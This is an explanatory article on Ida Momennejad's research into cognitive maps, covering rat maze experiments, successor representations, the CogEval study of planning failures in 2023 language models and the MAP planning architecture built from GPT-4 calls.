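# Ida Momennejad on cognitive maps and planning failures in language models

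## What is a cognitive map, and how can one test for it?

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how the states of an environment or task connect, which a person, animal or machine can use to plan routes it has never taken. The American psychologist Edward Tolman made the term famous in 1948, when he used it to describe what rats learn about mazes. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since applied it to people, and to non-spatial structures such as a circle of friends. In the 2020s, researchers began to ask whether language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, also have cognitive maps. Ida Momennejad, a cognitive neuroscientist at Microsoft Research in New York, investigated this with tests that psychologists first designed for rats and human volunteers.

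Momennejad studied software engineering in Tehran, then took a master's degree in philosophy of science in Utrecht and a doctorate at Humboldt University in Berlin, according to Microsoft Research's *Ida Momennejad*. Before joining Microsoft, Momennejad worked in computational neuroscience at Princeton and biomedical engineering at Columbia. Most of Momennejad's research is about how people build models of their surroundings and use memory to plan. It combines behavioural experiments and brain recordings with reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. At Microsoft, Momennejad has shifted towards building and evaluating generative AI, according to The Transmitter's *Ida Momennejad*.

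### Tolman's rats

In the first half of the twentieth century, most American psychologists explained learning as the strengthening of links between stimuli and responses. A rat turns left at a junction because turning left there has led to food before. In their review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Ray Dolan and Peter Dayan recall that the favourite comparison at the time was a telephone switchboard, connecting incoming signals to outgoing movements. On this view, the rat follows a chain of habits built up by reward and has no picture of the maze.

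*Tell me why* describes an experiment in which Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of hungry rats through a maze of T-shaped junctions. The first group found food at the end from the first day and got steadily faster. The second never found any and improved little. The third found none until the eleventh day, then caught up with the first group and even overtook it. If rats learned only from reward, the third group should have started on day eleven roughly where the first group had started on day one. They had apparently been learning the layout all along but had no reason to show it until there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

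Getting out of a maze is itself a small reward, so if every trial ended when the rat reached the empty food box, the third group had some reason to favour that box before the food arrived. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) discusses later experiments by Karn and Munn that bear on this possibility. Karn and Munn took one group of rats out of the maze only when they reached the future food location, and another group from wherever they happened to be. The first group gained more from its exploration, so the reward of leaving did have some effect, but the second group still learned faster than rats that had not explored. In a related experiment by Sutherland and Linggard, rats swam to a hidden platform after earlier exposure to a platform in a different place. They did worse than newcomers at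 first because they expected the platform to be elsewhere, but soon overtook the newcomers because their knowledge of the pool was still useful.

Tolman's 1948 paper, "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", relied on a second kind of evidence, which now looks less convincing. Tolman and two colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food by a winding path, with a lamp behind the food as the only light in the room. For the test, they blocked the path and opened a fan of 18 new ones. Of the 53 choices they counted, 19 were for the path that led almost straight to where the food had been. The next most popular path got 9. Tolman concluded that the rats had a map broad enough for them to work out a shortcut.

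Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 13 published studies of this maze, including the original, with 47 experiments in total. Animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32%, they favoured the paths next to the blocked one, which is roughly what a habit would produce. Some of the successes also look doubtful. One came from four blind rats, and human participants who seemed to find the shortcut turned out to be heading for a visual cue. The argument from latent learning survives, but the evidence that rats readily infer new straight-line routes is much weaker than the claim's fame suggests. Even Tolman's break with the psychology of his day is open to dispute, as Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that reading the 1948 paper in the light of later psychology badly distorts it.

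### Cells that track position

Tolman had no way to look for the map in the brain. By the end of the 1960s, researchers could use thin implanted wires to record single nerve cells in a freely moving rat. John O'Keefe used this method to study the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that matters for memory. He found cells, now called place cells, that each fired only when the rat was in one particular part of its enclosure. A different environment activates a different combination of place cells, so the hippocampus can hold many maps.

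In 2005 May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and colleagues reported a second kind of cell in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires at many locations, which together form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. The Nobel Assembly's *The Brain's Navigational Place and Grid Cell System* (2014), the scientific background to the prize the Mosers shared with John O'Keefe, credits grid cells with adding a measure of distance to the hippocampal map. It also describes recordings of similar cells in people with epilepsy who were awaiting surgery.

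This is strong evidence that brains hold something map-like, but weaker evidence about how an animal uses it, since a cell that tracks where a rat is may not help the rat choose where to go. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, point out that the activity of place cells depends on rewards and on how the animal usually moves, as well as on its location. They ask what representation would be most useful for gaining future reward, and propose a map of predictions. An agent using such a map can pass the latent learning test and still fail at planning, as a small example shows.

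### Six rooms

A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), such as rooms joined by doors or people joined by friendships. In a planning problem, each node is a state, a situation the agent can be in. A reward is whatever the agent is trying to collect. Planning means working out in advance a sequence of steps that reaches a good reward. The smallest piece of knowledge about such a graph is a state-action-state tuple, which records one possible step, such as (room 1, open door, room 3).

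*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) includes this problem as a prompt for language models. From a lobby you can enter room 1 or room 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds 50 dollars. You have walked both routes and are back in the lobby. Room 2 is the better choice.

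In one version, called reward revaluation, the rewards then change while the connections between rooms stay the same. You start in room 3, walk into room 5, and find 100 dollars in its chest. You then start in room 4, walk into room 6, and find the same 50 dollars as before. When you return to the lobby, the right choice is now room 1.

In the other version, called transition revaluation, the chests keep their original 10 and 50 dollars, but the doors change. You find yourself in room 3, where the door now opens onto room 6, and then in room 4, where the door now opens onto room 5. Room 1 is again the right choice, because the route through it now ends at the 50 dollars.

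Both changes call for the same switch, from room 2 to room 1. And in neither case did you start from the lobby, or set foot in room 1 or room 2, after the change. You have to carry the news back to the choice by reasoning, because no experience of the whole new route exists. (An agent that switched after any news whatever would also pass both tests, which is one reason to use many variants and not just these two.)

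### A map made of predictions

An agent could get through the first version without knowing the graph link by link. The method is called the successor representation, and it goes back to work by Peter Dayan. It is a stored prediction of how often each state will come up from a given starting state. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, a 2017 paper that Momennejad co-wrote, gives the definition:

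M(s, s') = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s') | s₀ = s ]

Here s is the starting state, s' is some other state, and t counts steps. The term 1(sₜ = s') equals 1 if the agent is in s' at step t and 0 if not. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less, and E takes the average over the paths the agent might follow given its usual behaviour. If R(s') is the reward in each state, the value of starting from s is

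V(s) = Σ M(s, s') R(s'), summed over all states s'.

With γ set to 1, distance does not matter. After the first walk through the six rooms, room 1 has entries of 1 in M for rooms 1, 3 and 5, and 0 for the rest. Room 2 has entries of 1 for rooms 2, 4 and 6, and 0 for the rest. Only rooms 5 and 6 hold money, so V(room 1) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 50 = 10 and V(room 2) = 0 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 50. The agent picks room 2 because its value is higher.

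When the agent learns that room 5 holds 100 dollars, it updates only R(room 5). M stays the same and is still correct. V(room 1) becomes 100 while V(room 2) is still 50, so the agent correctly switches to room 1.

When the doors are swapped, however, the agent chooses the wrong room. R has not changed, and the stored M still has room 1 leading to room 5, so the agent computes V(room 1) as 10 and V(room 2) as 50. It then walks through room 2 to the 10 dollars.

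The visits to rooms 3 and 4 correct this only in part. The standard learning rule, which Menezes and colleagues set out, adjusts the predictions for the state the agent has just left, using the predictions already stored for the state it has entered. When the agent steps from room 3 into room 6, it learns that room 3 leads to room 6. But it has not stepped out of room 1, so its predictions for room 1 stay out of date. If each step fully corrected the predictions for the room just left, the agent would value room 3 at 50 dollars and room 1 at 10, even though room 1 leads only to room 3.

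A planner that stores the separate links does not have this problem. It replaces "room 3, open door, room 5" with "room 3, open door, room 6", updates the link from room 4 in the same way, and traces the routes from the lobby again. It finds that the route through rooms 1, 3 and 6 pays 50 and the route through rooms 2, 4 and 5 pays 10. This takes more computation at the moment of choice, and the amount grows quickly in a large graph. An agent at the other extreme stores only a value for each room, 10 for room 1 and 50 for room 2, with no record of where the money comes from. It misses both changes until it walks the whole route again.

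| What the agent stores | At first | Room 5 now holds 100 dollars | Doors of rooms 3 and 4 swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One value per room | Room 2 | Room 2 (wrong) | Room 2 (wrong) |
| Successor representation and rewards | Room 2 | Room 1 | Room 2 (wrong) |
| Separate links and rewards | Room 2 | Room 1 | Room 1 |

The result in the middle row can improve if the agent replays old memories before it chooses. Replaying the step from room 1 to room 3 would copy the corrected prediction back to room 1. Brains may do something similar. Place cells that fired in sequence during a rat's run fire in the same sequence again during sleep.

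Tolman's original experiment cannot distinguish between the last two rows. M contains no rewards, so an agent can fill it in during ten days without food in the maze and use it as soon as food appears. Menezes and colleagues simulated this with 50 unrewarded trials followed by 50 rewarded ones, and their agents showed latent learning. Because M records where the agent tended to go, the agents did best when their earlier exploration had ended at the future reward site, much as Karn and Munn's rats did. Latent learning is therefore evidence against the agent with one value per room, but an agent can show it with much less than a full map.

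### What people do

Momennejad, Evan Russek and colleagues ran the sharper comparison on human volunteers in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), the study the six-room prompt is based on. Participants first learned two short sequences of images, one of which led to more reward than the other. They then saw only the later parts of each sequence, with either the rewards or the connections changed, and judged the two starting points again. In a second experiment, participants chose actions along the way instead of just watching.

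In both experiments, people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed connections. A pure planner that had learned about both changes equally well would adjust equally well to both. But people still adjusted somewhat to changed connections, which an agent relying only on a stored M would not do. A mixture of the two methods fits their behavior better than either alone.

The gap could also arise if people plan from separate links but are slower to revise a link than a reward. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a study of drinkers, includes a simulated planner of this sort among the rival models for its human data. It also tests policy revaluation, in which new rewards change which choice is best partway along a route. A stored M is then misleading because it reflects the old choice, even though every link is intact. Kahn, Bassett and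 Daw (2025) write in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that there is substantial evidence that people use a successor representation, but that how they acquire it remains unknown.

People do better on some of these tasks than on others, as Momennejad acknowledged in a Microsoft Research podcast, so a machine isn't unlike us merely because it handles changed rewards better than changed doors. To pass the tests, it still needs some ability to adjust. In Momennejad's words, a creature with a cognitive map has to be "sensitive and adaptive to local changes in the environment".

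The test has to change something because recall can produce the same answers as planning as long as nothing changes. Someone who has memorised "room 2, room 4, room 6, 50 dollars" can answer the first six-room question correctly without knowing how the rooms connect. After the doors swap, the best route is lobby, 1, 3, 6, which nobody has ever walked. Finding it requires joining the first part, seen on the original tour, to the last step, seen on the later visit to room 3. Shortcut and detour tests work the same way, by adding or blocking a door. Momennejad and colleagues note that machines built for planning had already failed tests of this kind. Dreamer V2, MuZero and PlaNet, reinforcement learning agents that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to choose actions, did not plan flexibly when the rewards changed.

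## What did the CogEval study do, and what did it find?

In early 2023, many researchers were crediting language models with human-like abilities. Momennejad and colleagues thought most of these claims rested on anecdotes, and that models might have passed some tests because they had seen the answers in training. They proposed a stricter procedure called CogEval and used it to test models for cognitive maps and planning. The models often did well on small, simple graphs, but on graphs made of clusters, even GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, made up doors, took needlessly long routes and went in circles.

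### The protocol

A researcher following CogEval first names the ability to be tested, then chooses tasks that have construct validity, meaning that they measure that ability. Momennejad and colleagues took their tasks from existing psychology experiments on human planning, including the two revaluation tests in the six-room example. The researcher then varies the tasks and adds controls, in case a model succeeds for some irrelevant reason, such as the rooms being numbered in order. The model answers each question many times, because its answers can vary. Finally, the researcher uses a statistical analysis to estimate how much the score depends on each factor that varied.

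Momennejad and colleagues stress that CogEval is a protocol for writing and analysing test questions, not a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions used to rank models by score. They suggest using CogEval for other abilities too, such as causal reasoning or working out what other people believe.

Momennejad and her colleagues adapted non-verbal experiments to avoid contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. For the same reason, they avoided an older planning benchmark and BIG-bench, a large public collection of test questions that OpenAI had flagged as contaminated. The original human experiments used videos or sequences of images, so as far as the researchers knew, there was no text version that a model could have been trained on. To check this, they referred GPT-4 to a figure in one of the original papers and asked it to explain the experiment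 and draw the map, which it failed to do.

This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was repeating memorized answers, though its training data surely included other puzzles about rooms and routes. Momennejad and colleagues put their prompts online, so anyone who tests a newer model with them has to consider again whether the prompts were in its training data.

### Models, graphs and tasks

The abstract lists eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and davinci-003; Google's Bard; Anthropic's Claude 1; a 52-billion-parameter model from Cohere; Meta's LLaMA-13B; and Alpaca-7B, a small LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions.

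The tasks used six graphs, all based on human experiments. One was the six-room graph, another was a tree with seven nodes, and a third doubled the length of the six-room routes and made some steps unpredictable. The other three were community graphs with 15, 16 and 21 nodes, made of dense clusters with few links between the clusters. A prompt could present a graph as rooms joined by doors, people joined by social ties or related objects.

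The study used 15 task conditions in five groups. In the traversal group, the model had to find a route to a target one, two, three or more steps away, or to the largest reward. One group tested changes in rewards and another tested changes in connections. The last two tested shortcuts and detours. In one shortcut prompt, a new door in the lobby leads to room 7, which leads directly to room 6, where there are 50 dollars. In the matching detour prompt, the usual door to the richest room is blocked, but the model can take a longer route through rooms 7 and 8. Some versions added a teleportation portal. Two of the shortcut conditions added a chain-of-thought prompt, which encourages a model to reason in steps before it answers.

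Momennejad and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, using values of 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, a model almost always picks the most likely next word, and at 1 its answers vary more. The researchers thought randomness could hurt planning, which needs precision, but might also help a model get out of a bad plan.

Momennejad and colleagues planned to collect 30 answers per prompt and temperature from the OpenAI models and one from each of the others, but the actual numbers were less consistent. In the supplement, they report 1 to 30 repeats for each combination of factors, with an average of 7.1. The scores for the OpenAI models are therefore more reliable than those for Bard or Claude.

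### What the scores depended on

To find out which factors mattered, they fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model of how the odds of a correct answer change with each factor. They added the factors one at a time and used chi-squared values to measure how much each improved the fit. A larger value means a larger improvement.

| Factor | Chi-squared | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
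| Graph | 3431.53 | 5 | below 0.001 |
| Model | 2357.87 | 7 | below 0.001 |
| Task condition | 2080.04 | 4 | below 0.001 |
| Domain (rooms or social ties) | 458.74 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| Temperature | 1.28 | 2 | 0.53 |

The shape of the graph improved the fit more than which model was used, even though the models ranged from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. Testing GPT-4 only on the six rooms would have made it look far better than it was. Graph and condition also interacted, with a value of 1651.33, so which tasks were hard depended a lot on the graph. Temperature made no detectable difference.

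The effect of domain is smaller but perhaps more informative. Rooms and friendships can form exactly the same graph, so a planner that had extracted the graph from the text should do about equally well on both, but these models did not.

I would not read too much into the order of the table, though.

 Chi-squared values also depend on how many answers there are of each kind and on the order in which the factors enter the regression.

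### The scores

The mean scores below run from 0 to 1, and each averages over several graphs and domains.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step path | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Two-step path | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Three-step path | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| n-step path (up to the longest in the graph) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
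| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Shortcut, no teleportation | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Same, with chain-of-thought prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the target was one step away, and got worse with each extra step. It did better when the rewards changed than when the connections did. People do too, but GPT-4's gap was small, and Momennejad and colleagues had no human scores on the same prompts. Its worst result was on policy revaluation, where the best choice partway along a route changes. Claude 1 did better than GPT-4 on the plain shortcut task, and davinci-003 did better at finding the route to the largest reward, scoring 0.66 to GPT-4's 0.58.

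A score of 0.60 can mean different things on different questions. The six-room problem has only two rooms to choose from, so guessing is right half the time. A model that has to write out a four-step route through 15 rooms will almost never get it right by luck. Averaging the two kinds of question hides this difference, which is a good reason to look at the mistakes themselves.

All these scores are for models from 2023. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* reports that newer models, trained to write out intermediate reasoning before answering, did far better than davinci-003 at finding paths in graphs given as lists of links. In *MindTopo* (2026), a test of reasoning about topological relations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on the easy planning tasks, while people scored almost 100%.

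### Three ways to get lost

Most of the striking mistakes came on community graphs. Suppose that rooms 1 to 5 form one cluster and rooms 6 to 10 another, that every room opens onto all the others in its cluster, and that the only door between the clusters joins rooms 5 and 6. The shortest route from room 1 to room 8 is then 1, 5, 6, 8. Momennejad and colleagues describe three kinds of failure, which in this example would look as follows:

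- An invented link: the model walks straight from room 3 to room 8, where there is no door.
- A needlessly long route: it goes 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8.
- A loop: it goes 1, 3, 4, 1 and is back where it started.

Over 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans included links that did not exist. Some models proposed a route through several rooms when the target was next door, but GPT-4 can rarely have done this, since it scored 0.99 on one-step paths.

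These mistakes are odd because the models had the information they needed. They did well when Momennejad and colleagues asked for the connected rooms as state-action-state tuples. But GPT-4 found the shortest path to a room one cluster away in 0 of 30 runs at temperature 0, and in at most 10% of runs at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.

At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the 30 failures at that setting may be little more than one wrong answer repeated. The runs at higher temperatures are better evidence, and at most 3 in 30 of them succeeded.

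A follow-up paper, *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2024), tested GPT-4 on a broader sample, using a community graph of the same kind and 20 different pairs of rooms for each path length. Without worked examples, GPT-4 solved 75% of the two-step problems, 40% of the three-step ones and 20% of the four-step ones. Of its moves on these problems, 9%, 13% and 18% respectively were invalid. Such errors accumulate over a long route. If each move has an independent 18% chance of being invalid, only about 37% of five-move plans contain no invalid move.

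GPT-4 could thus sometimes cross between clusters, but the follow-up also used an easier standard. GPT-4 averaged 5.25 moves on the four-step problems it solved, so a route did not have to be the shortest to count. Mondal and colleagues add that models could recognise invalid paths when asked about them separately.

### Why 15 rooms can be harder than 16

The models did worse on the seven-node tree than on a 12-node graph of parallel lines, and worse on the 15-node community graph than on the 16-node one, so the number of rooms does not explain the failures. Momennejad and colleagues write in their September 2023 preprint that the 15-node graph has three clusters, with fewer paths between them than the four clusters of the 16-node graph. When there are few paths between clusters, a route has to pass through particular rooms, and a planner that misses them cannot reach the next cluster. With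 more paths, more of the possible routes work.

The prompts also differed between graphs. Prompts for the simplest graphs described whole routes, so a model could often answer by changing one step of a route it had just read. Prompts for the community graphs listed only individual links, so the model had to assemble the route itself. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a graph's shape from the effect of how the prompt described it.

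A supplementary experiment varied the shape of the graphs more systematically. Momennejad and colleagues built graphs of three five-node clusters and added links inside the clusters step by step, from a line of nodes to a cluster in which every node was linked to every other. They asked GPT-4 to sort the nodes into clusters and compared its answer with that of a standard clustering algorithm. GPT-4 did better as the clusters became denser. The researchers took this as further evidence that it did not grasp the structure, but dense clusters are easier to tell apart, so almost any method would be expected to improve. Higher temperatures made GPT-4 worse at this task, although they had made no difference in the main experiment.

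### Telling GPT-4 how to search

In a second experiment, Momennejad and colleagues described a search method, either breadth-first or depth-first, and suggested that GPT-4 try it. Breadth-first search checks every room one step from the start, then every room two steps away, and so on, so it finds a shortest path if one exists. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes and then backtracks. It can find a path, but not necessarily the shortest, and the prompt included this caveat.

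They repeated each test 30 times at each temperature. Both instructions helped GPT-4 count the clusters in a community graph, though less at a temperature of 1 than at 0 or 0.5. Both also helped it find shortest paths within a cluster, and breadth-first search worked best at temperature 0. When the target was one cluster away, a task GPT-4 had done badly on, only breadth-first search at a temperature of 0.5 helped, and only slightly.

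The instructions described the methods in general terms and included no worked examples. Worked examples helped more in the follow-up by Mondal and colleagues. After seeing a few solutions with the intermediate steps written out, GPT-4 solved 95% of two-step problems, 79% of three-step problems and 47% of four-step problems.

Adding a chain-of-thought prompt also changed some scores sharply in the main experiment, though not always for the better. On the shortcut task without teleportation, it raised GPT-4 from 0.56 to 1.00 and GPT-3.5 from 0.52 to 1.00, but lowered davinci-003 from 0.49 to 0.09. On the shortcut task with teleportation, GPT-4 slipped from 0.54 to 0.50 while LLaMA-13B rose from 0.16 to 0.83. Such erratic results suggest that the scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompts, or that some of them rest on very few different questions. Either way, GPT-4 could do better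 than 0.56 on the task without teleportation.

### Mistakes in the paper

The final version, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, repeats several errors from the preprint. The abstract names eight models, but the table of scores has nine columns, including one for Pythia-20B, which the abstract leaves out. Elsewhere the text refers to 10 models. The regression has seven degrees of freedom for the model factor, which is consistent with eight models.

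The text gives a chi-squared value of 304.06 for domain, but the table gives 458.74. The smaller number also appears in the supplement among a different set of results, so it is probably left over from an earlier analysis. Both values are highly significant. A larger discrepancy is that the methods list object relations as a domain, but the regression covers only ordered rooms, unordered spatial layouts and social ties.

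For the models that answered repeatedly, the "standard errors" in the table of scores are probably standard deviations, which describe how much individual scores vary. They can't be standard errors, because the table gives 0.35 for GPT-4's score of 0.82 on two-step paths, and the standard error of 30 scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed about 0.09. If they are standard deviations, the averages are more precise than the table implies, but GPT-4's performance varied a great deal from one question to the next.

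None of this overturns the main pattern, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences between scores. The wording of the conclusion also changed between versions. One version, *Evaluating Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models with CogEval*, had the subtitle "No Emergent Planning", where "emergent" describes an ability that appears without being built in. The NeurIPS version dropped the subtitle and still says the models could not plan "out of the box", but only for graphs more complex than the simple ones on which they had done well.

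## Do the failures show that language models lack cognitive maps?

The failures show that GPT-4 and its 2023 rivals could not plan reliably without help. It is harder to tell whether they lacked cognitive maps, because a model with a good map can still fail to find a route if it searches the map badly. Later evidence points towards poor search. GPT-4 found most of the routes it had missed once a program split the work into small steps, and researchers who looked inside smaller models found that these models store links between things and join them when needed to answer a question.

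### From lost routes to missing maps

Momennejad and colleagues firmly claim that the models had no out-of-the-box planning ability, meaning none without added tools or special prompting. Anticipating the objection that GPT-4 did well on some tasks, they argue that a model that understood how the rooms connect would not solve one problem and then propose a route through a non-existent door in the next. They are less sure what explains the success on small graphs, but suspect that the models memorised the routes in the prompts.

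The tentative claim is about the cause. The failures "could be because" the models do not understand the structure of the environment. (Elsewhere in the paper they are bolder and write of "limited to no cognitive map capacities".)

Inconsistency is good evidence against reliable planning, but weaker evidence that a model lacks a cognitive map. Planning a route requires a record of the links between places, a way to search them, and a memory of where you have already looked. Without that memory, you can go in circles even with a perfect map.

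The models had some record of the links, since they could list them correctly as state-action-state tuples, so perhaps they had a map and failed to search it properly. But the links were in the prompt, and listing them takes little more than copying. Momennejad and colleagues also define a cognitive map as something that "facilitates planning", so links that a model cannot use for planning would not count as one. The dispute is therefore partly about the definition of a cognitive map. Whether the models represented the links still matters in practice, because a better procedure might fix a bad search but can't supply links that were never represented.

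Telling GPT-4 to use breadth-first search barely helped when the target was in the next cluster, which suggests that it lacked more than a method. But breadth-first search needs a running list of the rooms already visited and the rooms still to check, and the instruction did not make GPT-4 write one. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it has little room to search if it goes straight to the answer.

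Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, found that what a model writes before giving a route affects how well it handles grids larger than those it was trained on. They trained models to find routes through grids of up to 10 by 10 squares and tested them on grids of up to 20 by 20. Some models learned to give only the route, and others to trace it backwards before giving it. Neither kind did well on the larger grids. A third kind learned to write out the possible moves from each square until it reached the goal, and then to trace the route back. These models solved over 40% of grids at complexity level 25, although the hardest training grids were at level 15. Writing out the possible moves also takes more text than tracing the route alone, so the extra text may explain part of the gain. Simple prompting did not produce the same behaviour,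 which suggests that GPT-4 might have needed different training as well as more space to write.

The models also got a complete description of each environment in words, whereas people in the original experiments saw one state at a time. Momennejad and colleagues reply that both tasks require identifying the goal and inferring a route to it, and they consider this a sufficient answer. That seems fair for route-finding, but the researchers tested people's planning only after those people had shown signs of learning the environment. The nearest equivalent for the models was listing the links, which they did well.

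The study also did not test people on the same text. Momennejad and colleagues say they did not aim to compare models with people, which is a good answer to anyone who reads the scores as a contest but does not settle what the tasks measure. If people working without pen and paper also invented doors after reading a description of 15 rooms, inventing doors would not show that a reader lacks cognitive maps. When the host of a Microsoft Research podcast asked how hard the tasks are for people, Momennejad gave the example of Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that seems much easier for people than it was for GPT-4.

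### A planner made of GPT-4 calls

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks and 15 for four.

Taylor Webb, Shanka Mondal and Momennejad used this puzzle and CogEval tasks to test a system called the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP). They published the final version of their paper, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, in Nature Communications in 2025. They had noticed that language models can often do each part of planning when asked separately, but struggle to coordinate the parts. MAP therefore gives each part to a separate GPT-4 call, with its own instructions and usually two or three worked examples, and an ordinary program passes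 the results between the calls.

In the preprint, Mondal and colleagues disguise the puzzle so that GPT-4 cannot rely on descriptions of it in its training data. The disks become numbers in three lists, A, B and C. A number can move only from the right-hand end of one list to the right-hand end of another, and only if it is larger than every number already there. Suppose that 0, 1 and 2 are all in list A and have to get to list C. MAP works as follows:

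1. The TaskDecomposer sets a subgoal. Since 1 and 2 are blocking 0, the subgoal is to get them both into B.
2. The Actor proposes two possible moves, such as moving 2 to C or moving 2 to B.
3. The Monitor checks each move against the rules. If a move breaks one, the Monitor explains why and the Actor tries again.
4. The Predictor works out what the lists would look like after each valid move.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 from each of those positions, to look two moves ahead. The Evaluator then estimates how many moves would remain, and the program picks the first move on the most promising branch.
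6. The Orchestrator checks whether the lists match the subgoal. If they don't, the cycle starts again from step 2. If they do, MAP turns to the final goal, and it outputs the whole plan once it gets there.

The roles correspond loosely to parts of the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that people use for planning. For example, the anterior cingulate cortex helps detect conflicts and errors, as the Monitor does. The prompts don't mention the brain, and Momennejad said in the podcast that they don't need to.

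### How much MAP helped

Easterbrook and Momennejad give the main results in a talk that shares the article's title. GPT-4 alone solved 11% of three-disk problems, and MAP solved 74%. On four-step routes through a graph, the best rival method reached 50% and MAP reached 95%. The three-disk results are close to those Momennejad gave in the podcast in March 2024, which were 0 to 10% without MAP and about 70% with it, with no invalid moves.

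The preprint has more detail. The table below shows the percentage of problems solved. The middle column is for GPT-4 after it had seen a few solutions with the reasoning written out.

| Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with worked reasoning | MAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-step route | 20 | 47 | 95 |
| Route to the larger reward | 54 | 91 | 100 |
| Detour | 54 | 69 | 85 |
| Reward revaluation | 31 | 54 | 48 |
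| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 42 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |

MAP did no better than worked examples on reward revaluation. That task and the detour task had only 13 problems each, so one problem changes the score by almost eight percentage points and small differences mean little. On Tower of Hanoi, MAP reduced invalid moves to zero, from 30% with three disks and 50% with four. Mondal and colleagues write that MAP made no invalid moves on the graph tasks either, but their table lists 1% for the detour task.

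MAP did worse on three-disk problems when parts of it were removed. It solved 50% without the TaskDecomposer, 32% without looking ahead, and 27% without the Monitor. Without the Monitor, 31% of its moves were invalid.

The jump from 11% to 74% overstates the effect of the division into roles, because MAP also had worked examples and a strategy for choosing subgoals. GPT-4 solved 50% of the problems when it was given worked reasoning and the same strategy.

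MAP also needed a lot of computation. It made about 149 calls to GPT-4 for each three-disk problem and used about 109,000 input tokens (words or pieces of words), while prompting GPT-4 with examples took one call and about 800 input tokens. A version of MAP that reused earlier results made 42 calls per problem and solved 77%. More calls do not guarantee better plans. Tree of thought, an earlier method in which a model explores several lines of reasoning, made about 46 calls per problem and solved 6%.

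### What the repair implies

GPT-4 itself did not change between the failures and the successes. It could evidently do most of the separate tasks that planning needs, which makes it harder to attribute the original failures to a missing map. But MAP combines GPT-4 with a program that kept track of the current position, stored the plan so far and compared the options, so MAP's success does not show that GPT-4 could plan by itself. MAP's results therefore weaken Momennejad and colleagues' tentative claim about cognitive maps, but not their firm claim about planning.

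The four-step routes are the most telling case because MAP used neither subgoals nor look-ahead on them. The Actor named the next room, the Monitor checked that there was a door, and the Orchestrator checked whether the journey was over. To succeed 95% of the time, the Actor had to keep choosing rooms in roughly the right direction, which is hard without some grasp of the layout. The worked examples probably helped, since they could show where the clusters join. In a related test, MAP's score on routes to the larger reward fell from 100% to 80% when the examples came from a seven-node tree instead of the 15-node graph.

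MAP's mistakes support the same conclusion. Mondal and colleagues examined a run in which MAP failed on 6 of 24 three-disk problems. The Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made no errors. The Actor and the Evaluator erred in all six failures, and five of the six included a loop. GPT-4 could predict the exact result of a single move, but was much less reliable at judging whether the move brought the goal closer.

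### Looking for the map inside

All this evidence comes from models' answers. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, instead changed the internal states of 11 open-weight models, whose workings anyone can inspect. The models had from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model read two statements about three entities and then answered a question. The 14 settings included family trees, age comparisons and networks of biological interactions. In most settings, the larger models could work out relationships that the text only implied, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

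A language model computes a set of numbers, called activations, for each word it processes. Qin and colleagues recorded the activations for two texts, one in which Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol, and one in which Daisy, Eve and Fiona are related in the same way. Then they replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" and asked the model about Eve's family.

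The models had stored the relationships separately from the names. They treated Alice as Eve's mother, and Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, so Eve had taken over Beth's whole place in the family. If the models had attached the fact "has mother Daisy" to Eve's name, they would still have treated Daisy as her mother.

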